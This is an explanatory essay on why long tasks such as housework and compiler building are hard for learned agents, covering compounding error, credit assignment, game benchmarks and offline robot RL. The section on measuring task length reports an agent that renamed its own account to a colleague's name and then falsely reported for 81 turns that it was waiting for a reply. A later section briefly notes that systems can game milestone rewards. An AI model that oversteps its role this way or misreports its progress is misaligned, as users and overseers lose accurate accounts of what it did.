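# Why long tasks such as housework and whole-program software engineering are hard for learned systems

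## What makes a task long, and why length should matter

A long-horizon task, such as housework or a large software project, needs many steps, each depending on earlier ones, before anyone can tell whether the whole has succeeded. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, tend to do worse on such tasks than their skill at the single steps would suggest. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents built from language models, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the title phrase for the gap between a model's skill at single steps and the ability of an agent built on it to complete long tasks reliably.

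A longer task is harder to learn, because success is rare at first and it is hard to tell which actions caused it. It is also harder to carry out, even after a system has learned it, because small error rates compound over many steps.

### A kitchen and a compiler

In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, tested a robot on cleaning a messy kitchen. It had to wipe the countertop with a sponge and dry it with a paper towel, put leftover food in the fridge, move clean dishes from the rack to the cabinets, and wash the dirty ones with soap and running water. Each attempt could last up to fifteen minutes and contained eight subtasks on average. The researchers gave one point for each completed subtask.

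*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes a much larger job. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C language into instructions a processor can run. Each copy worked as an agent, with software around the model running the commands it produced and returning the results. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

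In both jobs, later steps depend on earlier ones. If the robot forgets the soap, careful rinsing will not get the plate clean, and an error in the part of a compiler that reads source code causes errors in what the later parts produce. Both jobs also require keeping track of what has been done. The robot has to remember whether it has washed both sides of a plate. Each new coding session began with no memory of earlier ones and relied on progress notes in the project's files. The two jobs differ considerably in other ways.

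| | Kitchen | Compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | About eight subtasks, each made up of many short bursts of movement | Nearly 2,000 sessions and 140 million tokens (word fragments) of output |
| Feedback | Cameras show at once whether a grasp held, but may not show whether a plate has had soap | Tests judge small pieces early; Linux runs only when nearly every piece works |
| Kind of action | Continuous movements | Text, chosen from a finite list of tokens |
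| Undoing a mistake | Sometimes impossible, as with a broken dish | Usually easy, since version control keeps earlier code |

### How a system learns to act

Both systems use a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes to its next action. The robot observes camera images, the positions of its joints and an instruction in words, while the coding agent observes the text of its instructions, files and test results.

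The two main ways to train a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people record demonstrations, for instance by steering the robot's arms through the job, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number that scores how well it did. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Many systems combine the two methods.

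The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps between its start and its end. Chen and colleagues treat it as a property of the task, separate from how much a model can take in at once and from whether the system retains information between steps. The kitchen robot's movement policy, for example, received less than a minute of past video, while a second policy kept a running summary in words, such as a note that three bowls were now in the top right cabinet. The robot used this summary to keep track of the task over a quarter of an hour.

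Reinforcement learning struggles with a long horizon mainly when the reward is sparse, meaning it arrives rarely, often only at the end of the task. Until its first success, the system may have nothing to learn from, so it has to explore by trying actions of unknown value to find reward. Random exploration quickly becomes less effective as tasks get longer. If a task consists of twenty choices between two options, and only one sequence earns the reward, a learner that guesses will succeed about once in a million attempts (2^20 = 1,048,576).

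Once a reward arrives, the system still has to determine which earlier actions caused the success or failure, a problem called credit assignment. A single pass or fail gives a fair amount of information about each of five actions, but almost none about each of five thousand. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in both training and evaluation across the work they surveyed, and found that researchers were responding by developing scores for individual steps.

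The search is harder still when the action space is continuous, meaning that actions are described by real numbers, such as joint positions, instead of chosen from a finite list. A gripper a few millimetres off target may or may not still hold the bowl. Imitation learning avoids much of the search because the demonstrations already contain successful sequences, but a robot trained this way can perform worse when its history differs from those in its training data. Torne and colleagues found this when they gave the robot a plain list of its past subtask instructions as memory. Each instruction appeared only once in most demonstrations, but in use the robot would fail to pick up a bowl and receive the same instruction several times in a row, and its performance fell.

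### Actions, clock time and human working time

People measure the length of a task in at least three units, and the choice of unit often changes how long a task seems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and they caused the failure.

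A count of actions can therefore mislead. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number a run takes, because repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. A long record may therefore reflect the system's failures rather than the length of the task. Clock time can mislead too, because it also depends on hardware speed and on how long the agent waits for other services.

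The time a skilled person would need for a task is a measure of its difficulty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this measure to define a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that takes a person two hours. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster, in large part because they take fewer actions. METR does not add up the time for unrelated work. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Such a collection lacks the dependence between parts that makes long tasks difficult.

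### Why small errors multiply

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every step must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance that the first two both succeed is p × p. Every further step multiplies the result by p again, so that

success = p^n.

With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, this gives 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so a system that gets 99% of steps right will fail at this task more often than it succeeds. To achieve a success rate s over n steps, a system needs p = s^(1/n). For an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, p has to be about 0.9993, or about seven errors per 10,000 steps.

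| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

The arithmetic can be read pessimistically or optimistically. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where he showed a slide calling models of the current type "doomed". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write the same relation as n = ln(s)/ln(p) and stress that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a system can finish. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the length of task that a system can finish about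 ten times greater. On this view, short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

Both readings depend on two assumptions that Sinha and colleagues name. One is that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step. Real failures may instead cluster, or become more likely after a first mistake. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of dependent requests to software services, assuming independence gave one model a predicted success rate of 35% over twenty segments. The measured rate was 72.7%, partly because the grading did not re-examine every intermediate step. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length cannot in general show how the failure rate changes within a task.

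The other assumption is that the system never recovers, so one error fails the whole task. But a person who drops a spoon while cleaning a kitchen can pick it up and carry on. A learned system can do the same only if it notices the error and acts on it, and the results from failed runs are discouraging. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any run removed the faulty state. A language model did the annotation. Because the sample includes only failures, the figures don't measure how often agents recover.

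### Splitting the task

The obvious way to handle a long task is to divide it. Instrumental decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks that are worth doing only because they advance the final goal. For example, opening the fridge is useful only because the mustard can then go in, and the part of a compiler that reads source code is useful only as part of the whole compiler.

A designer can write down the subtasks, or demonstrations can contain them as labels. Torne and colleagues, for example, trained on recordings in which written instructions such as "pick up bowl" marked the stages. A planning model can also produce subtasks during the work, as the upper of the robot's two policies did when it gave the lower one its next subtask. Carlini told each coding agent to break the problem into small pieces and let it choose what to work on. Training itself may also produce useful intermediate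 goals that nobody specified.

Dividing a task into stages does not make it more reliable if the steps themselves stay the same. Suppose we group the 100-step task, where each step succeeds with probability 0.99, into ten stages of ten steps. Each stage succeeds about 90% of the time, so all ten succeed with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The undivided task had a 37% chance of success, and the difference is due to rounding.

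Checking each stage and retrying failures makes the whole task more likely to succeed. Suppose that the check detects every failure and that the system may retry a failed stage once. A stage is then lost only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. All ten stages therefore succeed with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the system makes about eleven stage attempts on average instead of ten. With a check only at the very end, the system would have to repeat the whole task after a failure, and it would have to be allowed six full runs to pass 90%.

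This is the favourable case. More generally, if the check catches a share d of failures and a retry works with probability r, a stage succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × r.

With p = 0.9, a check that misses half the failures lowers success on the ten-stage task from 90% to about 57%. A perfect check followed by retries that work only half the time gives about 60%. Retries may well work poorly, because the cause of the first failure often affects the second attempt too. Wang and colleagues traced the fault in 56 of their 95 runs to a plan or policy that would repeat itself if the agent returned to an earlier state. On a smaller scale, the robot in *MEM* tended to repeat a failed grasp when it had no memory of the failure, and it learned to adjust only when training included the failed attempt along with a human correction. A retry also requires that the stage can start afresh. Old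 code is easy to restore, but restoring an agent's memory does not reverse a payment it has already sent.

The compiler project stalled when its subtasks had no separate checks. While the agents worked through suites of hundreds of tests, each failing test was a subtask with its own check, so the sixteen agents could each work on a different one. But building Linux was a single large test, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. They made progress again after Carlini wrote a program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. A failed build then narrowed the problem to a small group of files, and the agents could work on different groups.

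Checks can also help during learning. Suppose the puzzle of twenty choices gives a reward after every fifth correct choice, and the learner can resume from that point. One search of about a million attempts then becomes four searches of about 32 attempts each. These milestone rewards help only if the milestones lie on the way to the goal. If a milestone is badly chosen, a system can learn to collect its reward and go no further.

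For any long task, then, it helps to ask whether the length made it hard to find the reward, made it hard to assign credit, let errors accumulate, or required irreversible steps. It also helps to ask whether dividing the task into subtasks removed that difficulty.

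## Three games: Montezuma's Revenge, Minecraft and Dota 2

Video games let researchers study the difficulties of long tasks more or less one at a time. A game has an exact score, can be restarted at will and can run on thousands of computers at once, so when a system fails to learn one, lack of practice is rarely the reason. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge (1984), the main difficulty is finding any reward. Collecting a diamond in Minecraft requires making a long sequence of tools. A match of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and the winner is known only at the end.

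### Montezuma's Revenge: finding the first reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player steers an explorer through the rooms of an underground temple. The first points come from a key in the opening room. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb another ladder. None of these moves scores points, and the explorer loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull. Random play almost never reaches the key, because it moves the explorer up a ladder about as often as down, and one badly timed jump ends the attempt.

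In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, but it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. It estimated how many points each action would eventually bring, and it explored by replacing some of its choices with random ones. No attempt earned a point, so it had nothing to learn from. A standard form of tree search, which plans ahead by trying out sequences of moves in a copy of the game, also scored zero, according to *Go-Explore* (2019).

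Researchers then added bonuses for reaching unfamiliar screens. By 2020 the best score under standard test conditions was 11,618, against 4,753 for an average human player. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued that existing methods still had two weaknesses. They could lose track of a promising place and never go back to it ("detachment"). They also mixed random actions into the whole attempt, so they often failed to return to a distant place they had already reached ("derailment"). If a route takes 200 exact actions and the learner has a 5% chance of randomising each one, the chance of an undisturbed return is 0.95^200, about one in 28,000. Some errors are harmless on real routes, but the problem still grows quickly with distance.

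The method of Ecoffet and colleagues, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring. It repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a state from an archive of visited states, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to that state by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Shrink every screen along the way to a coarse image, so that similar screens count as one place.
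5. Add new places to the archive. If a known place now has a shorter or higher-scoring route, store that route instead.

The archive serves as a set of milestones that nobody had to write down. It stays manageable because many sequences of moves lead to the same place. In the puzzle of twenty two-way choices, every sequence might lead somewhere new, and the archive would then grow to more than a million entries.

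This kind of exploration produces recorded sequences of actions, which fail as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. The standard test introduces such differences by sometimes repeating the player's previous action. Go-Explore therefore has another phase, in which a policy learns from the recordings. The policy starts near the end of a recorded route, where reward is close, and training moves the starting point back along the route as the policy succeeds.

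The recordings reached 24,758 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and the trained policies averaged 43,791. When the researchers replaced the coarse images with the explorer's room, coordinates, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. The learning method was largely the same, and the fortyfold gain came from people specifying which differences between states mattered.

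Go-Explore also depended on loading saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a chosen shelf, with a reward only for success. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore quickly found successful routes by restoring the simulator to earlier states, and the policies trained on those routes worked in 99% of trials. A robot in a real kitchen can't undo a broken plate by loading an earlier state. The researchers also built a version that uses a learned policy to return to the chosen state instead of loading it, but the policy then has to learn the return journey as well.

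By 2020, learned systems could beat average human players on every game in the standard Atari suite. Go-Explore and DeepMind's Agent57 reached that level at about the same time, but Agent57 did so under easier, mostly predictable conditions.

### Minecraft: a chain of tools

Minecraft places the player in a randomly generated world made of blocks. A player who wants a diamond starts by chopping logs and turning them into planks, sticks and a crafting table. The player uses these to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, a furnace turns the ore into ingots, and an iron pickaxe made from the ingots can mine diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at twenty per second.

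*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) began with imitation. OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded the screen, keys and mouse. A model trained on these recordings learned to infer players' actions from video. It then labelled large numbers of YouTube videos, which show the screen but not the keys, and a policy learned to imitate the labelled play. About $2,000 of paid recordings was enough to make the online videos usable.

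Imitation gave reinforcement learning a much better starting point, because a policy that already chops trees and opens crafting tables comes across useful items far more often than a random one. OpenAI's researchers then trained the imitation policy further by trial and error, rewarding it for obtaining items along the way to a diamond pickaxe, and it learned to make diamond tools. People had provided both the behaviour it imitated and the list of items to reward.

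DreamerV3, the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and practises inside those predictions as well as collecting experience in the game. Every DreamerV3 agent trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. Several other strong algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

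But DreamerV3 earned a point for each of the twelve items in the chain the first time it obtained that item in an episode, so it did not have to discover the chain from a single reward for the diamond. It also received its inventory as data and could craft an item with one command, whereas a human player has to arrange the ingredients in a menu. The milestone rewards alone can't explain the result, since the other algorithms received them too and still fell short. But people had done much of the work of breaking the task into steps.

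*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never acted in Minecraft during training. It first learned to predict the video and imitate the players, then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside its own world model. It used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, including for crafting.

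The researchers defined 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or placing a crafting table, and gave each its own reward based on event records in the data. For the test, they wrote an ordered list of 25 instructions, which began with getting ten logs and twenty planks and ended with an open-ended instruction to mine diamonds. The agent therefore had both rewards for intermediate steps and instructions on what to do next.

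Hafner and colleagues also tested versions without the prompts, so we can see how much the prompts helped. The table gives the share of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each version obtained an item. All three versions start from the same kind of world model.

| Item | Imitation without prompts | Imitation with prompts | Dreamer 4: prompts and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
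| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 22.0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on the stone pickaxe came with the prompts. Reinforcement learning mattered more for later steps in the chain, and only the version trained with it found any diamonds. It found them in seven episodes, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

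The sharpest drop comes at the end, where only about one in forty of the episodes with an iron pickaxe led to a diamond. Agents that made the pickaxe took about 13 of the 60 minutes on average, so they had time left. One possible reason is that this stage is itself a long task that nobody had divided into steps. The agent has to find a rare kind of block underground, guided by a single instruction. Another is that the agent could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, which would make it hard to search a cave system without covering the same ground again. The researchers did not test either explanation.

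For comparison, Hafner and colleagues ran the OpenAI policy that had only imitated videos. By their count, it had learned from 270,000 hours of play, about a hundred times as much as Dreamer 4. It made sticks in 53% of episodes but never made a pickaxe.

### Dota 2: twenty thousand decisions without a hierarchy

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although this figure counts 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

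Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame. In a 45-minute game, it made about 20,000 decisions for each of its five characters. Each decision was a choice among an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the character. One network mapped what it had observed directly to the next action, with no separate level for choosing subgoals. Five copies of this network controlled the five characters.

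Midway through the project, OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own team, had generally believed such long games would need a fundamental advance such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns larger units of behaviour as well as single actions.

#### How far ahead the reward reached

Most reinforcement-learning systems give later rewards less weight, using a number called the discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. The system learns to maximise

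r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward after the next step, r₂ the reward after the one following, and so on. With a low γ, the system pays attention only to what happens soon. With γ very close to 1, distant rewards count, but each action then shares in the credit for everything that happens for a long time afterwards, which makes the learning signal noisy.

The half-life of a reward is the delay at which its weight falls to one half. If that takes k steps, then γ^k = 1/2, and so

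k = ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − γ).

One step in OpenAI Five lasted four frames, or 0.133 seconds of game time, so multiplying k by 0.133 gives the half-life in seconds. The team raised γ during training. The table uses two values from the 2018 post and the final value, 1 − 1/6300, from *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019).

| γ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in game time | Weight of a reward 20,000 steps away |
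|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5 minutes | 0.25% |
| 0.99984 | 4,367 | 9.7 minutes | 4.2% |

At the lowest of these values, a win at the end of a full game has practically no influence on the opening moves, while at the highest it has a small but usable influence. To test whether a longer half-life helped, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a half-life of about two minutes and continued its training with different discounts. Agents with longer half-lives won more often, up to the longest half-life tested, though the gains became smaller.

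Dreamer 4 relied on its 20 tasks because a reward for the diamond alone could not have taught the agent to chop its first tree. It used γ = 0.997 at twenty actions per second, which by the same calculation gives a half-life of about 12 seconds. Over the 24,000 actions that a diamond usually takes, the weight of the final reward would shrink to about 5 × 10⁻³².

OpenAI Five learned from fragments of games. Each computer sent off its data after 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, so most fragments contained no win or loss. The network therefore also learned to estimate how much reward was still to come, and training used this estimate in place of the rest of the game after each fragment ended. If an attack late in the game led to victory, the estimate for the situation just before the attack rose first. Later updates could then raise the estimates for the situations that led up to it. Credit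 for a win could therefore spread back over many minutes of play, although each calculation covered only a small part of a game.

#### What the reward contained

The team also gave rewards well before the end of a game. A win was worth 5 points, but characters also gained or lost reward for what they did along the way:

- Destroying a defensive tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points, and destroying a barracks earned 6.
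- Each unit of gold earned 0.006 points, with a smaller amount for experience.
- A character's death cost 1 point.
- During part of training, straying from an assigned area of the map cost 0.15 points per second.

Late stages of a game produce much more gold and fighting, so the researchers reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that both sides could not gain reward at once. Many of the rewards were for milestones chosen by people who knew the game.

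People also wrote fixed rules for choosing which items and abilities to buy, which items to keep ready, and how to control the courier that delivers items. The system could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

In 2018, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months. Updating the network alone took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or roughly 6.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. A second run, which used the finished set-up from the start, needed about a fifth of that computation and produced a system that won over 98% of its games against the original.

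#### Did it show that hierarchy is unnecessary?

OpenAI Five reached the highest level of play in Dota 2, a game of 20,000 decisions, without a built-in hierarchy, though what replaced the hierarchy is less clear.

The team ran two experiments with a reward only for winning or losing. The earlier one used a version of the game with one player on each side. Training took about ten times as long and reached a semi-professional level, below that of the team's best agent. In the later one, on the full game, Berner and colleagues used a much higher γ, with a half-life of about 40 minutes. The agent learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently and reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the scripted opponent and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. On this scale, a lead of about 8 points means winning four games in five. The experiment was small, so a longer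 run might have closed some of the gap.

Milestone rewards were thus not necessary for competent play, though they greatly reduced the training needed. Nobody ran a full-scale experiment that rewarded only winning, so we don't know whether they were necessary for beating the champions.

Even the agents rewarded only for winning had an advantage that Montezuma's Revenge does not offer. OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, mostly against its current version and sometimes against older ones. When two equal teams play, one wins, even if both play at random. Every game therefore ended with a reward to learn from, and the opponent improved at the same pace as the learner. A household robot that tries random movements gets no such regular reward, because most of its attempts at washing up would fail.

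There is also some evidence that the network formed intermediate goals of its own. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict what OpenAI Five's characters would do from its internal state. These networks could often predict, 30 to 90 seconds in advance, which building a character would attack, and the predictions came earlier for agents with more training. This makes it plausible that the system had learned something like a hierarchy. However, the evidence is indirect, because the internal state also describes the current position, and a good observer might predict an attack from the position alone. The researchers did not change the supposed goals to see whether the characters would act differently.

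OpenAI Five suggests that dense rewards, self-play and vast amounts of practice can replace a designed hierarchy when a fast simulator is available. It doesn't show whether a hierarchical system would have reached the same level with less practice, because the team didn't train one for comparison. Most controlled tests of learned hierarchies use simulated robots.

### ARC-AGI-3: games that state no goal

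In the three older games, people knew what counted as progress and could build that knowledge into rewards or prompts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes that help. Its turn-based puzzle games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying actions. Each game has several levels, which combine its rules in increasingly difficult ways. The levels still provide some milestones, since completing one shows that the player has understood something.

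The foundation has published 25 of the 135 games and keeps the rest for testing, so developers cannot train on those directly. People who had never seen the games solved all of them, but in March 2026 every leading AI model scored below 1%. The best result at launch was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

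These percentages reflect how efficiently an agent plays as well as which levels it completes. In the formula that *Schema* (2026) gives, later levels count for more, and the score for each completed level depends on (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a human needed and a the number the agent needed. In a game with five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, an agent that completes only the first three, as efficiently as the human, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs five times as many actions, it scores 1.6%. A very low score may therefore mean that an agent achieved almost nothing or that it used many more actions than a human.

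The games are also visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. The text versions did not match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are spatial, and the paper did not reproduce the human advantage in efficiency. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the initial difficulty came from having to see the grid and use few actions.

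Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% three months later, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. By the end of July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores used the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

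Much of the remaining problem was memory. On the standard harness, a model keeps the notes it chooses to keep but loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning between actions and summarised older material when it ran out of room. By OpenAI's own measurement, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. ARC Prize later ran its own tests of Astra. At the same reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on one that preserved its reasoning. It reached 99.9% on the second harness at a slightly lower effort. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting 62.7% and 99.9% as the model's results.

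Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of an unfamiliar game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. DreamerV3 had needed up to 100 million steps to learn enough about Minecraft to find a diamond. Astra worked out the rules of much simpler games while playing them, but it had already been trained on a great deal of other material.

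Here, a general ability to remember helped much more than a strategy that people had prepared. In a test with Duke University, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game people had built a special harness for, and 0% on a game they had not prepared for. The harness that raised Astra's score contained no game-specific knowledge. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made the same distinction when he accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all users and ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark.

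It is less clear how far the newer models' skill extends beyond this kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considered this pattern consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

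## Robot puzzles in simulation: shortening the horizon

Simulated robots are easy to run, so researchers can train systems with and without a hierarchy and compare them. The robots' actions are continuous because the policy has to set the motion of an arm or a whole body at every step.

One large comparison used offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. The recordings consist of transitions, each made up of a situation, an action and the situation that followed. If the recordings cover the behaviour a task requires, the system doesn't have to explore, so any remaining difficulty must have another cause.

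### A billion recorded steps

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether offline methods could solve long tasks if they simply had more data. They used four tasks based on OGBench, a collection of simulated robot problems:

- A robot arm moves eight cubes to set positions.
- A robot arm solves the puzzle Lights Out on a board of 20 buttons, where pressing one button also switches its neighbours.
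- The arm solves the same puzzle with 24 buttons.
- A humanoid robot walks through a very large maze, controlling its whole body.

In each task, the system receives a goal and gets a reward only for reaching it. Scripted controllers produced up to a billion transitions per task, about a thousand times as many as earlier studies typically used. The scripts moved random cubes to random places, pressed buttons in any order and walked to random positions without regard to the test goals, so the system had to learn how to combine these actions to reach them.

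The researchers also removed difficulties unrelated to length. They gave the learner exact positions instead of camera images, and its goals included only what mattered, such as where the cubes should end up. They dropped some test goals that might have required behaviour that the recordings didn't contain.

They then tested four standard methods. Flow behavioural cloning (flow BC) imitates the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and SAC+BC estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and favour actions with higher estimates while staying close to the recorded ones. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns which situations tend to follow an action.

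With eight cubes, all four methods scored zero however much data they had. On the 20-button board, IQL succeeded in 20% of trials with ten million transitions and 19% with a billion. With both amounts of data, it reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four.

With only two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved as the data grew, which suggests that the scripts and the code were sound. But fewer objects also mean fewer arrangements, so this check does not separate the effect of a task's length from that of its complexity. The researchers also tried nine changes to SAC+BC, including other network designs, larger batches and five times as much training. The largest network had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. Several changes helped in the maze, but none helped across all four tasks as much as shortening the horizon.

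### How errors build up in estimated values

IQL and SAC+BC both use temporal-difference learning. Like OpenAI Five, they estimate the value of a situation, which is the reward still to come. The method adds the reward for the next step to the current estimate for the situation that follows, and uses the sum as a target for the new estimate.

Consider a chain of four states, A, B, C and D, that leads to a goal. Every step costs one point, so

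target for a state = −1 + estimate for the next state.

Suppose that each estimate comes out 0.1 above its target. Working back from the goal gives these values:

| State | True value | Target | Estimate | Error against target | Error against true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | −2 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | −3 | −2.8 | −2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A | −4 | −3.7 | −3.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

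Each target includes the error in the estimate for the next state, so if every estimate misses its target by ε in the same direction, the error grows to H × ε over H steps. The training score does not show this growth because it measures only the distance between each estimate and its target, which is ε at every step. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel and their total grows more slowly.

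An n-step return reduces the number of times an error passes back. It adds up the rewards from n recorded steps before it uses an estimate:

target = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + estimate for the state n steps later.

With two-step returns, the estimate for A depends on the estimate for C and skips B. The estimates are −1.9 for C and −3.8 for A, so the error at A falls from 0.4 to 0.2. In general, with n-step returns, the error in a task of H steps is passed back about H/n times instead of H times.

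Discounting also limits how much errors accumulate. With γ = 0.999, the value Park and colleagues used for their robot tasks, a constant error in each estimate can add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000, times its size. With 50-step returns, the limit is 1/(1 − γ⁵⁰), or about 20 times, if each estimate is as accurate as before.

To test whether errors accumulate in practice, the researchers built an artificial task called a combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The correct action moves the learner one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so the learner has to memorise the whole combination. The researchers compared one-step and 64-step versions of the deep Q-network, the method that had scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. Both versions trained on data that covered every state, so neither had to explore,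 and both had to memorise the same combination.

As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's success fell faster than the other version's. The two versions had similar errors against their targets, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true values, and these errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

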